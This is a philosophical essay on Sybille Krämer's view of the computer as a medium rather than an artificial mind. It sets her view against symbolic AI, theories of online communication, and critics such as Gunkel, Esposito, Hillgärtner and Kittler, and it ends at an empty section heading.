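# Sybille Krämer on the computer as a medium rather than an artificial mind

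## Which picture of the computer did Krämer turn away from?

Sybille Krämer is a German philosopher who has written on seventeenth-century rationalism, on writing and number systems, and on media. She held a chair at the Free University of Berlin from 1989 to 2018. She argued that we understand a computer better as a medium than as a machine that thinks. By a medium she means an intermediary that makes content available and tends to go unnoticed. Most of the argument appears in a 1997 essay and in *Medien, Computer, Realität*, a volume she edited in 1998. Her earlier books on calculation already contain much of the case against seeing the computer as a thinking machine.

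### The thinking machine

The picture Krämer turned away from goes back to 1936, when the British mathematician Alan Turing described a human clerk doing sums (the word "computer" still meant such a person). He wanted to define what it is to compute something by a fixed method. The clerk works on paper ruled into squares, sees only a few squares at a time, and is always in one of a finite number of "states of mind". The symbols in view and the current state determine whether the clerk changes a symbol or looks at a different square, and which state comes next. Turing added that the clerk could stop at any point and resume later from a written note of how to go on, so the note can replace the state of mind. A machine that reads and writes symbols by following a table of such rules can compute whatever the clerk can.

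Twenty years after Turing modelled a machine on a person, a group of American researchers took the machine as a model for the person. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College for 1956, and their proposal gave the field the name "artificial intelligence". They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who both came to Dartmouth, stated the idea in its boldest form in 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as a physical device that holds patterns serving as symbols, joins them into larger expressions, and has processes that create, copy, change and delete those expressions. They held that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. "Necessary" means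 that analysis will show anything intelligent, people included, to be a symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to behave intelligently.

On this view it makes no difference whether the system consists of neurons or transistors. In *Künstliche Intelligenz* (1993), a report for the German engineers' association VDI, Cremers, Haberbeck and colleagues described the classical approach in similar terms, with cognition as the rule-guided manipulation of symbolic representations and human biology as irrelevant. They thought that the neural-network research of the day differed only in method, since its practitioners also assumed that technical means could model mental processes.

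### Sums on paper

Krämer came to the subject through the history of mathematics. *Symbolische Maschinen* (1988) is a history of the idea of formalisation, and *Berechenbare Vernunft* (1991), the thesis that qualified her for a professorship, deals with calculus and rationalism in the seventeenth century. The "symbolic machine" of the earlier title is a set of written rules for handling signs, which a person can follow without knowing what the signs mean.

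School multiplication, such as 47 times 36, is an easy example. The pupil starts with the 6. Seven sixes are 42, so she writes 2 and carries 4. Four sixes are 24, and the carried 4 makes 28, which she writes in front of the 2 to get a first row of 282. Next she multiplies by the 3. Seven threes are 21, so she writes 1 and carries 2. Four threes are 12, and the carried 2 makes 14. She writes this second row, 141, one place further to the left. Adding column by column from the right, she gets 2, then 8 + 1 = 9, then 2 + 4 = 6, then 1, so the answer is 1692.

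At each step, the pupil looks up a pair of digits in a memorised table and puts a mark in a certain place. The second row moves left because the 3 in 36 stands for thirty, so 141 in that position means 1410. But she does not need to know this. If her teacher had drilled the shift into her as a bare rule, she would still get 1692. The choice of symbols does not matter either. If she swapped the digits for ten letters and changed the tables to match, the same moves would produce a string of letters that translates back into 1692.

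The outcome is a truth about numbers because somebody set up a correspondence beforehand. In her own chapter of the report that Cremers and colleagues edited, Krämer makes this the one requirement. The objects of a field must match the signs of a calculus so that the rules for forming and transforming signs capture the lawful relations between the objects. People can then solve problems by working through the rules, which turns a mental activity into a hands-on, technical one. Krämer adds that a real machine can carry out any procedure that a symbolic machine can. She therefore treats the development of symbolic machines as the prehistory of artificial intelligence.

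That prehistory goes back at least to the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, when written calculation with decimal place values turned the use of a symbolic machine into what Krämer calls a cultural technique, a socially learned practice in which people use symbols as tools. Algebra came later. *Die besondere Wirkmächtigkeit des algebraischen Denkens* (2025), a lecture on the teaching of mathematics, quotes a passage from *Symbolische Maschinen* in which she describes the mathematical formula as an innovation without precedent. She writes that it arose where eastern and Greek traditions met and knowledge of procedures gained the status of justified science.

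By the seventeenth century philosophers wanted the same certainty outside mathematics, and Krämer finds a disagreement among them that matters for her later work. Descartes designed an artificial language of figures, modelled on geometry, to keep people's attention on what the symbols meant. Leibniz thought the whole advantage of a calculus was that people could stop attending to meaning. While calculating, they can follow the rules blindly and behave like machines, or "spiritual automata" in Leibniz's phrase. He hoped for a universal calculus that would generate every true sentence and decide whether any given sentence was true. Twentieth-century logicians proved that such a calculus is impossible, but the idea of reasoning as the blind handling of signs survived.

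It also undermines the inference from "the computer calculates" to "the computer has a mind", which assumes that calculation requires thought. The pupil gets 1692 without thinking about numbers. If her correct sum is no evidence that she understood it, then the same sum from a machine is no evidence that the machine did. Krämer likewise writes that rationalist philosophy and artificial intelligence are related only in the technique of knowing, and that the point of this technique is that one can execute it without mind. Neither Descartes nor Leibniz took the machine as a model of the mind.

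A defender of symbolic AI might fairly warn against resting too much on this argument. Newell and Simon could accept every step, because their thesis was that enough operations of this kind, suitably organised, amount to intelligence, not that each operation takes understanding. Long multiplication is no counterexample to that thesis. One may also doubt whether the pupil leaves her mind out of it altogether, since she has to see the columns and recognise her slips. The argument therefore removes one reason for crediting computers with minds but leaves open whether there are others. Jürgen Seetzen, another editor of the engineers' report, concedes there that nobody can give a simple logical proof that a machine equal to human beings is impossible, because evolution produced human beings.

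Krämer's second objection depends on a richer idea of mind. For the rationalists, she argues, to have a mind is to be a subject: someone who can say "I" and who answers for what they do. In Descartes's account of judgement, the understanding only supplies ideas, and the will affirms or rejects them. Error therefore resembles sin, since both are failings of a responsible person. Researchers in artificial intelligence want a concept of mind that leaves out the subject, so that it can apply to machines as well as humans. Krämer compares this with the blows that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud dealt to human self-regard. She objects that it separates intellectual abilities from moral ones, a "moral amputation" of our image of ourselves, and she judges the loss too great. That is a reason to keep the older concept wherever responsibility is at stake, but a weaker reason to think the newer one false,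 because an accurate concept can still involve such a loss.

The chapter also suggests how far she still was from her later position. She uses the word "medium" for writing and for Descartes's artificial language, but she calls the products of artificial intelligence as a technology *Denkzeuge*, a play on the German word for tools.

### A complaint from 1986

Her objection to describing machines in human terms may be older than any of these books. In *Vom Schein der Selbsttätigkeit zur Illusion von Selbständigkeit*, a study of how people personify computers, Tietel (1996) cites a Krämer-Friedrich, listed in the bibliography with the first name Sybille, who had criticised the "anthropomorphic" view of machines as substitutes for mental work. She complained in 1986 that people who take this view do not distinguish enough between how a human being does the work and how a machine does it. The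 paper also appeared in English as "Information Measurement and Information Technology: A Myth of the Twentieth Century" in *Philosophy and Technology II* (1986), edited by Mitcham and Huning, a volume of selected papers from a conference in New York in September 1983.

Krämer and Krämer-Friedrich are very probably the same person. The first name and the subject fit. Alois Huning, who co-edited the volume, worked at the University of Düsseldorf, where Krämer qualified as a professor in 1988, and the word "myth" appears again in the title of her 1997 essay. The only evidence against the identification is that the EconBiz library record *Sybille Krämer* does not list the double name among her alternative spellings. None of this is proof, but if they are the same person, she was objecting to anthropomorphism about a decade before she wrote on the computer as a medium, so the objection cannot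 have come from her turn to media.

The 1986 complaint does not fit perfectly with the idea of the symbolic machine. According to the complaint, person and machine do the same job in different ways, but written arithmetic shows that a person can do the job in the machine's way. One can reconcile the two by saying that the difference lies in what the person could do besides calculating. A pupil can stop and ask what the shifted row means, which the rules do not provide for. Someone who observed only the calculation would not find this difference.

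Tietel sets Krämer beside several computer scientists who shared her worry. In 1984 Susanne Maaß feared that the expression "human-computer communication" would encourage people to humanise the machine, and Frieder Nake complained that leading members of the profession kept using such language. In 1989 Edsger Dijkstra wanted to ban it from computer science because he had met too many programs that supposedly "wanted" or "knew" things, and it had caused avoidable confusion every time. Carl Adam Petri disagreed. He held that beginners need a human image of the computer, since nothing else in their experience behaves in such varied ways, and that they correct it over the years. Tietel's own group discussions with public employees in Bremen give his view some support. The participants scolded and coaxed their computers and giggled about it, but they always knew they were dealing with a machine.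 Some of the language Dijkstra wanted to ban may have been less of a mistake than he thought.

### The computer becomes a medium

While philosophers argued over whether computers think, the machines on people's desks were changing. The media scholar Lutz Ellrich recalls in *Die Computertechnik als Gegenstand philosophischer Reflexion* (2005) that early computers were seen as automata or tools and used accordingly. The word "medium" became attractive only after computers gained new abilities and uses. The computer scientist Wolfgang Coy described one such change in 1993, in a passage that Tietel quotes. Older programs took an input, calculated and delivered an output. A program on a personal computer runs in an open loop. It executes a stretch of an algorithm, waits for a keystroke, a mouse movement or a signal from a modem, then executes the next stretch and waits again. Coy wrote that the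 computer becomes a technical medium in this kind of interactive use. Tietel sensibly adds that everything inside the machine is as algorithmic as before, and that the change appears only when one looks at user and machine together.

A year later Norbert Bolz, Friedrich Kittler and Georg Christoph Tholen brought out the collection *Computer als Medium*, and Bolz's introduction called the computer the leading medium of the present. Ellrich lists four reasons that people have had for the label:

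- Computers record, store and reproduce images and sounds.
- They integrate other media in two directions. A computer can combine all earlier media in one "universal medium", and software can also go into each of the older devices.
- They create relations between people. Coy wrote in 1994 of the networking of "mediated cooperation", which moves attention away from the features of the device and from what a single user can do with it.
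- They open up data spaces and virtual realities in which people move about, where previously a person sat in front of a serviceable object.

Ellrich thinks that networks and virtual worlds were decisive. That seems right, because a tape recorder stores sound and nobody needed a new theory for it. But none of the four reasons rules out a thinking machine. A computer could connect people, or house a virtual world, and also have a mind. Those who called it a medium had changed the question from what happens inside the device to what happens between people through it, and had left the old question unanswered.

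Calling the computer a medium did not necessarily mean rejecting the idea of an electronic brain. Ellrich points out that Marshall McLuhan, the best-known media theorist of the 1960s, belongs with the German philosophers of technology Ernst Kapp and Arnold Gehlen, who understood technology as an extension or replacement of human organs. In that scheme, the computer is an extension of the brain, which is close to the Dartmouth group's starting point. Anyone who used the word "medium" to argue against the idea of a thinking machine therefore had to say what kind of medium they meant.

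Krämer was late in calling the computer a medium. Coy and Nake were writing about the computer as a medium in 1993, while her own book of 1994, the year of the Bolz collection, was *Geist, Hirn, Künstliche Intelligenz*, which the Berlin literature festival's page *Sybille Krämer* (ilb) lists with the subtitle "contemporary models of thinking". The objection to describing machines in human terms was also widely shared. She did join the dispute over artificial intelligence early, and Cremers and colleagues name her with Coy and Luft among the Germans who had asked whether AI developers and philosophers share an image of the human being. Her distinctive contribution was the history of calculation, which offered evidence that people had mechanised a part of thinking on paper centuries before anyone built a computer. In 1997 she combined that history with the idea of the computer as a medium.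 In a sentence from that year, which Ellrich quotes, she argues against the organ-extension theory that the computer also does something for which human behaviour and thought offer no model.

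## Can internet interaction be described without treating machines as people?

The 1997 sentence that Ellrich quotes is on page 86 of the essay "Vom Mythos 'Künstliche Intelligenz' zum Mythos 'Künstliche Kommunikation'". Its full title in English is "From the Myth of 'Artificial Intelligence' to the Myth of 'Artificial Communication', or: Is a Non-Anthropomorphic Description of Internet Interactions Possible?" It appeared in *Mythos Internet* (1997), Stefan Münker and Alexander Roesler's edited collection on the hopes and fears that people had attached to the internet.

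Krämer's answer appears to be yes. People who go online deal with texts and other symbols, and they can take part only by becoming symbols themselves. Wenzel (2002) reports this answer while surveying theories of online communication in *Computergestützte Kommunikation zwischen Interaktion und Interaktivität*. He draws on the 1997 essay and one from 2000, "Subjektivität und Neue Medien". The phrases he quotes come from the later essay, so some of the wording below dates from 2000, although the question dates from 1997.

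### The two myths

Artificial intelligence, the first myth, rests on the assumption that a computer does the same kind of thing as a thinking person. By 1997 Krämer regarded this as an outdated way of modelling the machine on the human being. Dickel (2022), in *Die Imagination der Kommunikation*, describes how people have been fascinated by one aspect of the computer after another since the mid-twentieth century. Artificial intelligence almost disappeared from view for some decades before it became a central theme again, and in the 1990s people were fascinated by the network instead.

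The second myth, artificial communication, rests on the assumption that what happens over a network is a conversation. Wenzel distinguishes two versions of this belief. The strong version is that a person and a machine can hold a dialogue, for instance when somebody surfs the web. The weak version is that people in a chat room hold a dialogue with each other, much as they would face to face. He quotes the French philosopher Pierre Lévy, who expected digital networks to take us from Descartes's *cogito*, "I think", to *cogitamus*, "we think".

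In her title, Krämer criticizes both myths as anthropomorphic. Her reasoning, as far as one can reconstruct it from the title and page 86, is that people start with a familiar human scene, either someone thinking or two people talking, and look for it in the machine. They then judge everything the machine does by how well it matches that scene. For example, they see a chat room as a conversation with the voices and faces missing.

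The charge fits the strong version, that a website converses with its visitors, better than the weak one, that two people converse in a chat room. Anyone who holds the strong version ascribes a human ability to a machine, as the founders of symbolic AI did. The weak version doesn't require this, since there are people at both ends. It repeats the old mistake only in a looser sense, by treating face-to-face conversation as the standard for something else.

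### No model and no measure

Krämer distrusts such standards because, she writes, the computer also does something for which human behaviour and thought provide neither a model nor a measure (p. 86). Long multiplication has both a human model and a human measure, since pupils did it before machines did and a machine's speed and accuracy can be compared with theirs. Ellrich offers the wheel as an earlier invention that fits the human pattern badly, because it takes a lot of imagination to relate its motion to any human way of walking. People don't judge wheels by the standards of walking either.

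Krämer's claim is harder to defend for the computer than for the wheel. Every step a computer takes has a model in what Turing's clerk does on paper, and her own history of calculation depends on this point. Her claim still holds if it concerns what people encounter when they use the machine rather than its internal steps. For example, a thousand clerks could in principle calculate a virtual landscape, but their written calculations would not let anyone move around in it.

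Krämer's claim is modest because it includes the word "also". She needs only one activity that has no human model to refute the theory that all technology extends or replaces a human organ. She leaves room for other activities in which a computer does resemble a thinking person, so her argument on page 86 does not refute artificial intelligence.

### People who turn into text

Krämer's argument starts with the printed book. She sees it as an achievement that readers cannot interact with a book, while internet enthusiasts saw this as a defect that computers would repair. A reader is far from the author in time and space and can take in the message at a distance, which people in the same room cannot do. In the 2000 essay she calls the creation of this distance a culture-founding act, because only then can ideas of subjectivity and objectivity arise. Wenzel explains part of how this happens.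 Print gives every reader the same words, so each can form an interpretation and compare it with other people's. Readers can also consider whether a statement is true separately from whether its author is sincere.

Krämer argues that networks do not abolish this distance, even though people can answer each other within seconds. She writes in 2000 that people can act in the network only insofar as they turn into symbolic expressions. Other users meet a nickname and the sentences that go with it. She calls such figures *Chiffrenexistenzen*, "cipher existences", which are depersonalised and do not present anyone's inner perspective. As evidence she points to the surplus of theatricality and rhetoric in online exchanges. This is suggestive at best, because people also put on a show in person, at parties for example, and at the time it was largely an open question how often chatters invented an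 identity rather than describing themselves truthfully.

Wenzel's report gives no grounds for crediting Krämer with the ideas that nobody is bound by their words online or that the exchange is a kind of play. The word *Unverbindlichkeit*, a lack of commitment that comes with anonymity, is Wenzel's own, and the idea that digital channels let users play with their social identity comes from Udo Thiedeke, another theorist in his survey. Krämer's cipher account does seem to leave open who answers for a cipher, although she had earlier insisted that to have a mind is to answer for what one does. The obvious candidate is whoever typed the words, which brings a person back into the account.

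Wenzel cites the 1997 essay alone for only one point, which concerns intertextuality, the way texts refer to other texts. When people read books, these connections stay implicit and inside the reader, but on the web they lie outside, in the machines that process the symbols, and the network becomes a special form of collective memory. This is hard to reconcile with page 86. If machines now do outside the head what readers used to do inside it, human memory looks like a model after all, and the organ-extension theory regains some plausibility. Krämer could reply that strangers could never search a reader's memory, but this difference makes the network a very unusual memory without removing the comparison.

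### Seven lines from a chat room

Uwe Wirth's chapter in Schlobinski's collection *Von hdl bis cul8r* (2006) discusses a short German chat log that illustrates what the two descriptions can each explain. A user called SPOOKY remarks that something has just shot past. Findalf complains to Hausdrache that something is terribly slow. Arktikus writes to GFi about carnival. Next comes an announcement that desertstorm is entering the room, followed by a statement that ruebennase ("turnip nose") is still bored. GFi asks, "Carnival in Herne?" Finally, SPOOKY greets ruebennase and asks why ruebennase is bored.

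If we describe this as a conversation, there are at least seven people in a room. Two of them are chatting about carnival when a newcomer walks in. Somebody sighs, and a friendly stranger asks what is wrong while GFi talks across them. The computer hardly appears in this description. At most, it is the doorman who announces the new guest's name.

The other description draws on Wirth. When a person types a line and presses Enter, they have not yet addressed anyone. The line is only an instruction to the server, the central computer that runs the chat. The server processes the line and sends it to all participants, including the person who typed it, and Wirth holds that only this return transmission completes the utterance. The server sends lines out strictly in order of arrival, without interpreting them, so it does not keep an answer next to its question. GFi's question about carnival appears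 between the line about ruebennase's boredom and SPOOKY's reply because it arrived between them, not because GFi interrupted anyone. When the server is overloaded, the delays grow, and a chat that had resembled a telephone call in writing becomes more like an exchange of messages on answering machines.

This description also makes sense of why chatters announce their own boredom in the third person, which few people would do at a party. Wirth observes that chatters state outright the moods that the writer of an epistolary novel would leave the reader to infer. They use third-person sentences, smileys, or a "g" between asterisks for a grin. The line about ruebennase has the same form as the line about desertstorm, which is of a kind that chat software typically produces automatically when somebody logs in. A reader could not tell from the form alone which line a person had composed, so the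 two lines illustrate well how people turn into symbolic expressions.

Yet SPOOKY's question would be pointless if SPOOKY took ruebennase for a string of letters rather than a person who may really be bored. Bettina Heintz, whom Wenzel also discusses, points out that people online lack a shared setting for checking statements, so they judge whether the other person's words are consistent and whether that person deserves trust. The second test makes no sense without a writer behind the nickname.

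Wenzel also reports an argument by Tilmann Sutter for dropping the concept of interaction. In the smallest unit of interaction, one person acts, another responds, and the first responds in turn. On Usenet, a system of public discussion groups, people break off and resume so often that this unit never forms. But the chat log seems to contain one. Arktikus's line to GFi includes the words "him too", so it probably answers something GFi wrote earlier, and GFi then replies to Arktikus. If so, Sutter's argument holds for only parts of the internet.

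Wenzel complains that theorists who stress the difference between online exchange and conversation mostly study mass communication, while their opponents mostly study exchanges between individuals. Krämer's answer is indeed most convincing for strangers who post in public, and less so for two friends who email each other, since each friend knows who wrote the message and can hold the other to what they wrote.

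### Is the computer a participant?

The American philosopher David Gunkel thinks that describing internet interaction in terms of people and a medium leaves out what the machine contributes. *Beyond mediation* (Gunkel, 2009) criticises research on "computer-mediated communication", which began in the United States with studies of email and chat. It uses Robert Cathcart and Gary Gumpert's 1985 distinction between communicating *through* a computer and communicating *with* one. Media researchers studied almost entirely the first, which fitted the standard model of communication. In that model, formalised by Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver, a channel connects a sender and a receiver. The researchers treated the computer as the channel and stopped paying attention to it.

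Gunkel's main argument is that theorists cannot dismiss the changes computers make to messages as noise. When a telephone line distorts a message, they can set the distortion aside as an accidental fault of the channel. But people use computers *because* they change messages. Computers reduce, expand, file and index messages, and generate new ones in reply. Gunkel quotes the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who observed in 1985 that a person using a computer may receive a message quite different from what any human being sent. Gunkel's examples include ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum exhibited in 1966 and that seemed to converse with its users, and junk email, which computers generate and other computers filter out before anyone reads it.

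He concludes that the computer is in the position of an "Other" in the exchange, and that we must ask what we owe it and how it should respond to us. He keeps the older research as a special case within a wider theory, just as Newton's physics became one after Einstein.

Krämer and Gunkel argued directly about chatbots in 2025. The replies below are reconstructions from her position in 1997 and 2000, not her own replies. She could begin by agreeing with Gunkel about the neutral channel. He connects that idea with McLuhan's theory that media extend human organs, which Krämer rejects on page 86. The chat server also shows that a machine can thoroughly rearrange an exchange without taking part in it.

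She could then question the step from "the computer changes messages" to "the computer is an Other". Wenzel describes much the same facts without treating the computer as a participant. A tape recorder can process a signal only as a whole, for instance by filtering out a band of frequencies, whereas a computer can process each unit of information and use the reader's behaviour as data. A news portal can therefore record which topics a reader calls up and offer only those next time. Wenzel considers whether to call this merely greater "responsiveness" in a mass medium. That term would suit Krämer's position, and it also covers the spam filter.

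ELIZA is the harder case because Weizenbaum wrote its rules but not the reply that a particular user reads, and he was not addressing that user. If a medium has to stand between two people, one of them is missing here. Krämer's description handles this better than the research Gunkel criticizes, since the user deals with a text that a symbolic machine has assembled by rule, partly from the user's own words, and such a text needs no sender. But she must then explain what the machine mediates between. Gunkel's objection succeeds against the view of the computer as a go-between for people, and it applies to Krämer only to the extent that this is all she means by "medium".

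### Communication without a thinking partner

The Italian sociologist Elena Esposito is a harder critic for Krämer to answer, because she agrees that the machines do not think. Wenzel reports that Esposito held much the same position as Krämer in 1995. She argued then that computers hardly reduce the anonymity of the mass media but make messages more specialised, so people can start a highly specialised process of communication without forming a personal relationship. She later made "artificial communication" a positive term. In *Kommunikation mit unverständlichen Maschinen*, Esposito (2024) still uses the word "communication" for exchanges with machines we do not understand.

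Krämer can call internet interaction "communication" because she uses the theory of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In that theory, communication consists of information, an utterance and an understanding, and it happens when a receiver understands an utterance as conveying information. The two sides need not share any thoughts. Luhmann thought it a mistake to define communication by shared thoughts, since nobody can look into another mind. For example, when someone uses a search engine to find a good soup recipe, the user learns something new and understands it. The search engine ranks pages using links that other people made, which requires no thought. This counts as communication under Luhmann's definition, even though only the user is intelligent.

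Krämer could object to the word "communication" itself (again, these replies are not her own), because people who hear it will imagine a partner, however a sociologist defines it. Computer scientists such as Dijkstra had warned about this kind of language in the 1980s. Mike Sandbothe, whose essay directly precedes hers in the 1997 collection, suggests a milder view of borrowed words. In an English reworking of that essay, he explains that metaphors boom in times of transition because they let us put the transition into words (Sandbothe 2000). On that view, "communication" might be a useful stopgap. Krämer could hardly insist on a ban anyway, since her own title contains the word "interactions".

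A better reply would start from Luhmann's claim that a receiver has to distinguish information from its utterance, the act of conveying it. One can then ask who conveyed the recipe. If the user thinks that the search engine did, the user is treating the machine as a speaker, which repeats the old mistake of treating machines as people. If the user thinks of the cook who wrote the recipe and the people who linked to it, the machine is a medium between human beings. Krämer could say that she has already described both cases, so "artificial communication" does not name anything new.

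Esposito could answer that there is a third possibility, in which a user treats the result as a selection that might have turned out differently but doesn't picture anyone making it. Most people probably use a search engine this way most of the time. If so, Esposito has supplied a description of networked interaction that does not turn machines into people, which Krämer asked for in her title, and has done so using the term that Krämer called a myth.

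## What makes a computer a medium and not a tool?

Krämer meant more by "medium" than a go-between for people, the sense that Gunkel later criticised. She explained this in 1998 in *Medien, Computer, Realität*, her collection on new media and people's ideas of what is real.

*Das Ding namens Computer*, a study of how scholars talk about computers, reports that by the end of the 1990s people had got used to calling computers media and spoke of an earlier phase in which computers had been calculating machines. The study cites the introduction in dating this change. It also criticizes scholars in this debate for discussing the concept of a medium and hardly looking at the computer. That is a fair description of Krämer's own chapter, "Das Medium als Spur und als Apparat" ("The Medium as Trace and as Apparatus"), which deals with writing, cameras and tape recorders as much as with computers. By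 contrast, another contributor, the media theorist Friedrich Kittler, wrote about hardware.

### The trace

Krämer starts from the fact that people overlook a medium while it works. We hear music, not sound waves, and see pictures, not pixels. We notice the medium only when there is noise on the line, an operation fails, or somebody deliberately misuses the device. The fullest account of her chapter is in Hillgärtner (2008), *Das Medium als Werkzeug*, a thesis that defends the opposite view of the computer.

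Krämer thinks this transparency is an illusion, because the material of a sign always conveys more than its user means. She calls this surplus a trace. People interpret both traces and signs, but nobody leaves a trace to communicate something. In her words, traces say nothing to us and instead show us something.

The speaking voice is an example. A man phones a friend and says that he is fine, but his voice is hoarse and trembles slightly. He did not choose these features, yet the friend may gather from them that he is ill and frightened. In the 2006 collection *Stimme*, Kolesch and Krämer present the voice in this way, as a trace of the speaker's individual and social body.

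Hillgärtner reports a less obvious example from the 1998 chapter. Linguists who follow Ferdinand de Saussure say they study speech, not writing, yet they describe speech as a series of separate sounds, each defined by its difference from the others. Krämer argues that they have projected features of writing onto speech. Letters on a page are separate, whereas a speaker who says "dog" runs the three sounds together. If she is right, writing left its trace on the theory of linguists who believed they had excluded it. Hillgärtner notes that the French philosopher Jacques Derrida had already made this argument.

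Krämer's concept of the trace falls between two views of media. Marshall McLuhan held that the medium is the message. For example, he thought the real message of printing was its effect on society, such as the rise of nationalism, whatever the books were about. The opposite view, found in the research that Gunkel criticised, is that a medium is a neutral channel. The philosopher Hans-Dieter Bahr, whom Hillgärtner compares with Krämer, offers a compromise. In Bahr's view, faxing a declaration of love instead of posting it adds a note of spontaneity only if the lover meant it to, and not if the lover had just run out of stamps.

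Krämer holds that a medium can affect what a message conveys without anyone intending it to. A fax may look hurried whatever the sender's reason for using it, and the recipient may like the message a little less. She agrees with McLuhan to this extent, but she does not equate the medium with the message, because there must be a message for the medium to leave its trace on.

A difficulty remains, because almost anything can leave a trace. In *Die Frage nach dem Medium als Frage nach der Vermittlung*, Wirth tests Krämer's later claim, from 2003, that media help to shape whatever they transmit. He imagines a postman who eats bread and honey on his round and makes the envelopes sticky. This leaves a mark on the letters but does nothing to help deliver them. Wirth therefore separates such accidents from the properties that make transmission possible. Krämer needs a distinction of this kind. The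 alphabet would meet Wirth's condition, since there would be no written word without letters.

### A walk through an unbuilt school

The other half of Krämer's title concerns technology. A tool helps people do more easily what they already do, while an apparatus opens up experiences or procedures that they would not have without it. A pocket calculator is a tool because people already multiplied on paper. A sound recorder is an apparatus because without one nobody could listen to a conversation from the year before. Krämer concludes that the point of media technologies is "world-making" and not better performance. She adds that what they make possible perhaps cannot be measured against anything human beings do. The 1997 essay makes the same claim on page 86 without the "perhaps".

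Suppose a client puts on a headset to visit a school that an architect has designed but nobody has built. The headset has a small screen for each eye. The computer tracks her head movements, works out from the plans what each eye would see, and redraws both pictures many times a second. When she looks round a corner, she sees the next corridor. *Der Verlust des Zeugen*, an essay on pictures that surround the viewer, places such headsets at the end of a line that includes the nineteenth-century panorama, the stereoscope and wrap-around cinemas. The headset began as a military invention and let people walk about in an image for the first time.

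Calling the computer a tool explains part of this. The computer saves the architect a great deal of drawing, which may be why the firm bought it. But it also lets the client walk through a school that does not exist, which no slower, manual method allows. A cardboard model comes closest, but the client has to stay outside it. Calling the computer a mind explains even less, because the client would see the same corridor whether or not the program knows what a school is.

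Calling the computer a medium explains why she talks about the corridor and not the screens, and why she notices the screens as soon as the picture lags behind her head movements. It also explains how she might mistake a trace of the headset for a property of the school. If the headset shows her less at the edges than her eyes normally take in, the corridor may seem cramped and she may ask for a wider one, even though neither the architect's intentions nor the program accounts for that impression.

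### Is it not plainly a tool as well?

Hillgärtner objects that media theorists have used the word "medium" to get rid of the word "tool", to users' disadvantage. Film and television made people into an audience, whereas a computer lets them produce and alter things. He fears that a theory focused on the aspects of a medium that nobody controls will turn them back into an audience.

He gives an everyday example of tool use. The program in which he wrote his thesis could not count characters, so he joined several small programs on the command line: one stripped out the formatting, another counted the remaining characters, and dividing by 2,200 gave the number of standard manuscript pages. None of these programs was made for that purpose, and he combined them as one might combine tools from a toolbox. Describing the computer as a world-making apparatus would miss this kind of use.

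Krämer can accept all of this. People can count pages by hand, so by her definition he was using the computer as a tool. Her distinction then applies to uses rather than devices, and the same machine can be a tool in one use and an apparatus in another.

But Hillgärtner, following Bahr, also doubts that even the older tools merely extended what people could already do. We say that a hammer is a stronger fist, but we can see the fist as a kind of hammer only because we already have hammers. If so, the first hammer also opened up something new, and hammering seems an ordinary human activity because people have done it for so long. The difference between tool and apparatus is then a matter of degree, and it changes over time. In a century, visiting unbuilt schools may be something people "already do". Krämer therefore loses a sharp boundary, though she can still contrast the client's visit with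 the faster drawing.

Hillgärtner's account of what happens behind the screen also offers some support for Krämer's view. When a user "removes" a file, the computer usually deletes only the entry that points to it, and the data stay on the disk until other data overwrite them. There are no folders on the disk either. A calculating machine produces images of tools, and the user handles those images. Hillgärtner concludes that machine, tool and medium are inseparable in a computer, and that none of the three descriptions rules out the others. This seems right to me, but it means that a computer often has to work as a medium before anyone can use it as a tool.

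### What happens to the calculating?

The media scholar Hartmut Winkler has complained that enthusiasm for the computer as a medium hides the calculating that computers do. He uses the concept of a medium himself, and his 2004 definition, summarised by Hillgärtner, lists six features: media connect people in society, are symbolic, are technical, impress a form on what people communicate, overcome space and time, and remain invisible. The last four would suit Krämer very well. Winkler's complaint is therefore about what people overlook when they apply the concept to computers.

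Florian Cramer, another critic, made a similar objection on a mailing list in 2002. Computers are programmable calculating machines that can imitate every technical medium, from the gramophone to video, but that does not make them only media. A bank's computer works out how far a customer may overdraw an account, and a computer in intensive care controls the machine that keeps a patient alive. Cramer thought the concept of a medium no longer made sense of such cases. Even someone who joins a mailing list deals with a program that receives signs and sends its own.

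Hillgärtner replies that Cramer takes "medium" too narrowly, as a channel for transmitting signs. Cramer would call the network a medium if one left out the computers connected to it, but the devices that direct its traffic are themselves computers, so the channel cannot be separated from the calculation. This is a good reply about networks, but it does not cover the bank's overdraft calculation. Krämer's wider concept does not cover it either, because the calculation opens up no new experience for anybody and leaves no trace on a message. "Medium" is better understood as a description of some uses of computers than of the machine as such.

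Winkler's complaint also applies to the uses that the concept does fit. If a medium goes unnoticed when it works well, then users of a computer will overlook the calculating, and so will a theorist who attends only to their experience. Suppose the school's corridors look brighter in the headset than they ever will in the building, because the program uses a simplified rule for light. Anyone who wants to explain this trace has to examine the rule.

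### Kittler and the hardware

Kittler's contribution to the 1998 volume, "Hardware, das unbekannte Wesen" ("Hardware, the Unknown Being"), is about the same invisibility, but he blames it on a software company that dominated the market. The company had announced that computers would soon be as unobtrusive as washing machines, and that users would no longer need to care what went on inside them. Kittler called this promise a threat. According to him, the company planned in an internal memorandum to treat its users just as it treated computers. In another essay, he interpreted the "protected mode" of Intel's processors, which reserves certain privileges and restricts access to the machine, as a sign of how companies make users obedient.

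Krämer presents invisibility as a general feature of media, like the transparency of air. Kittler adds to her account by showing that a company can also want invisibility and design for it. The screens work well enough that the client in the headset does not notice them, but she also cannot inspect the program, perhaps because somebody decided to lock it.

Kittler rejects the word "tool" as firmly as Krämer does. He writes that anyone who has tried to turn vague intentions into program code knows how severely the formal language deforms them, so the influence runs from the machine to the programmer. Krämer could call this deformation a trace. But when she wrote about Kittler in 2006, she put time rather than hardware at the centre of his theory. On her reading, technical media matter to him because they let people manipulate the otherwise irreversible order of events, for example by playing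 a recorded conversation backwards. This view brings him close to her idea of the apparatus.

Krämer and Kittler disagree about what the machine is. Hillgärtner credits Kittler with turning attention from the content of media to their technology, but thinks he exaggerates and gives the machine an essence that competes with human beings. Norbert Bolz went further in the introduction to *Computer als Medium*, where he announced that artificial intelligences were about to challenge us in our last proud domain, thinking. Bahr objected that such authors talk about devices as if they were acting subjects. Krämer avoids treating the machine as a rival by claiming that people and machines have no common measure, so they cannot be compared and therefore cannot compete.

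### The messenger

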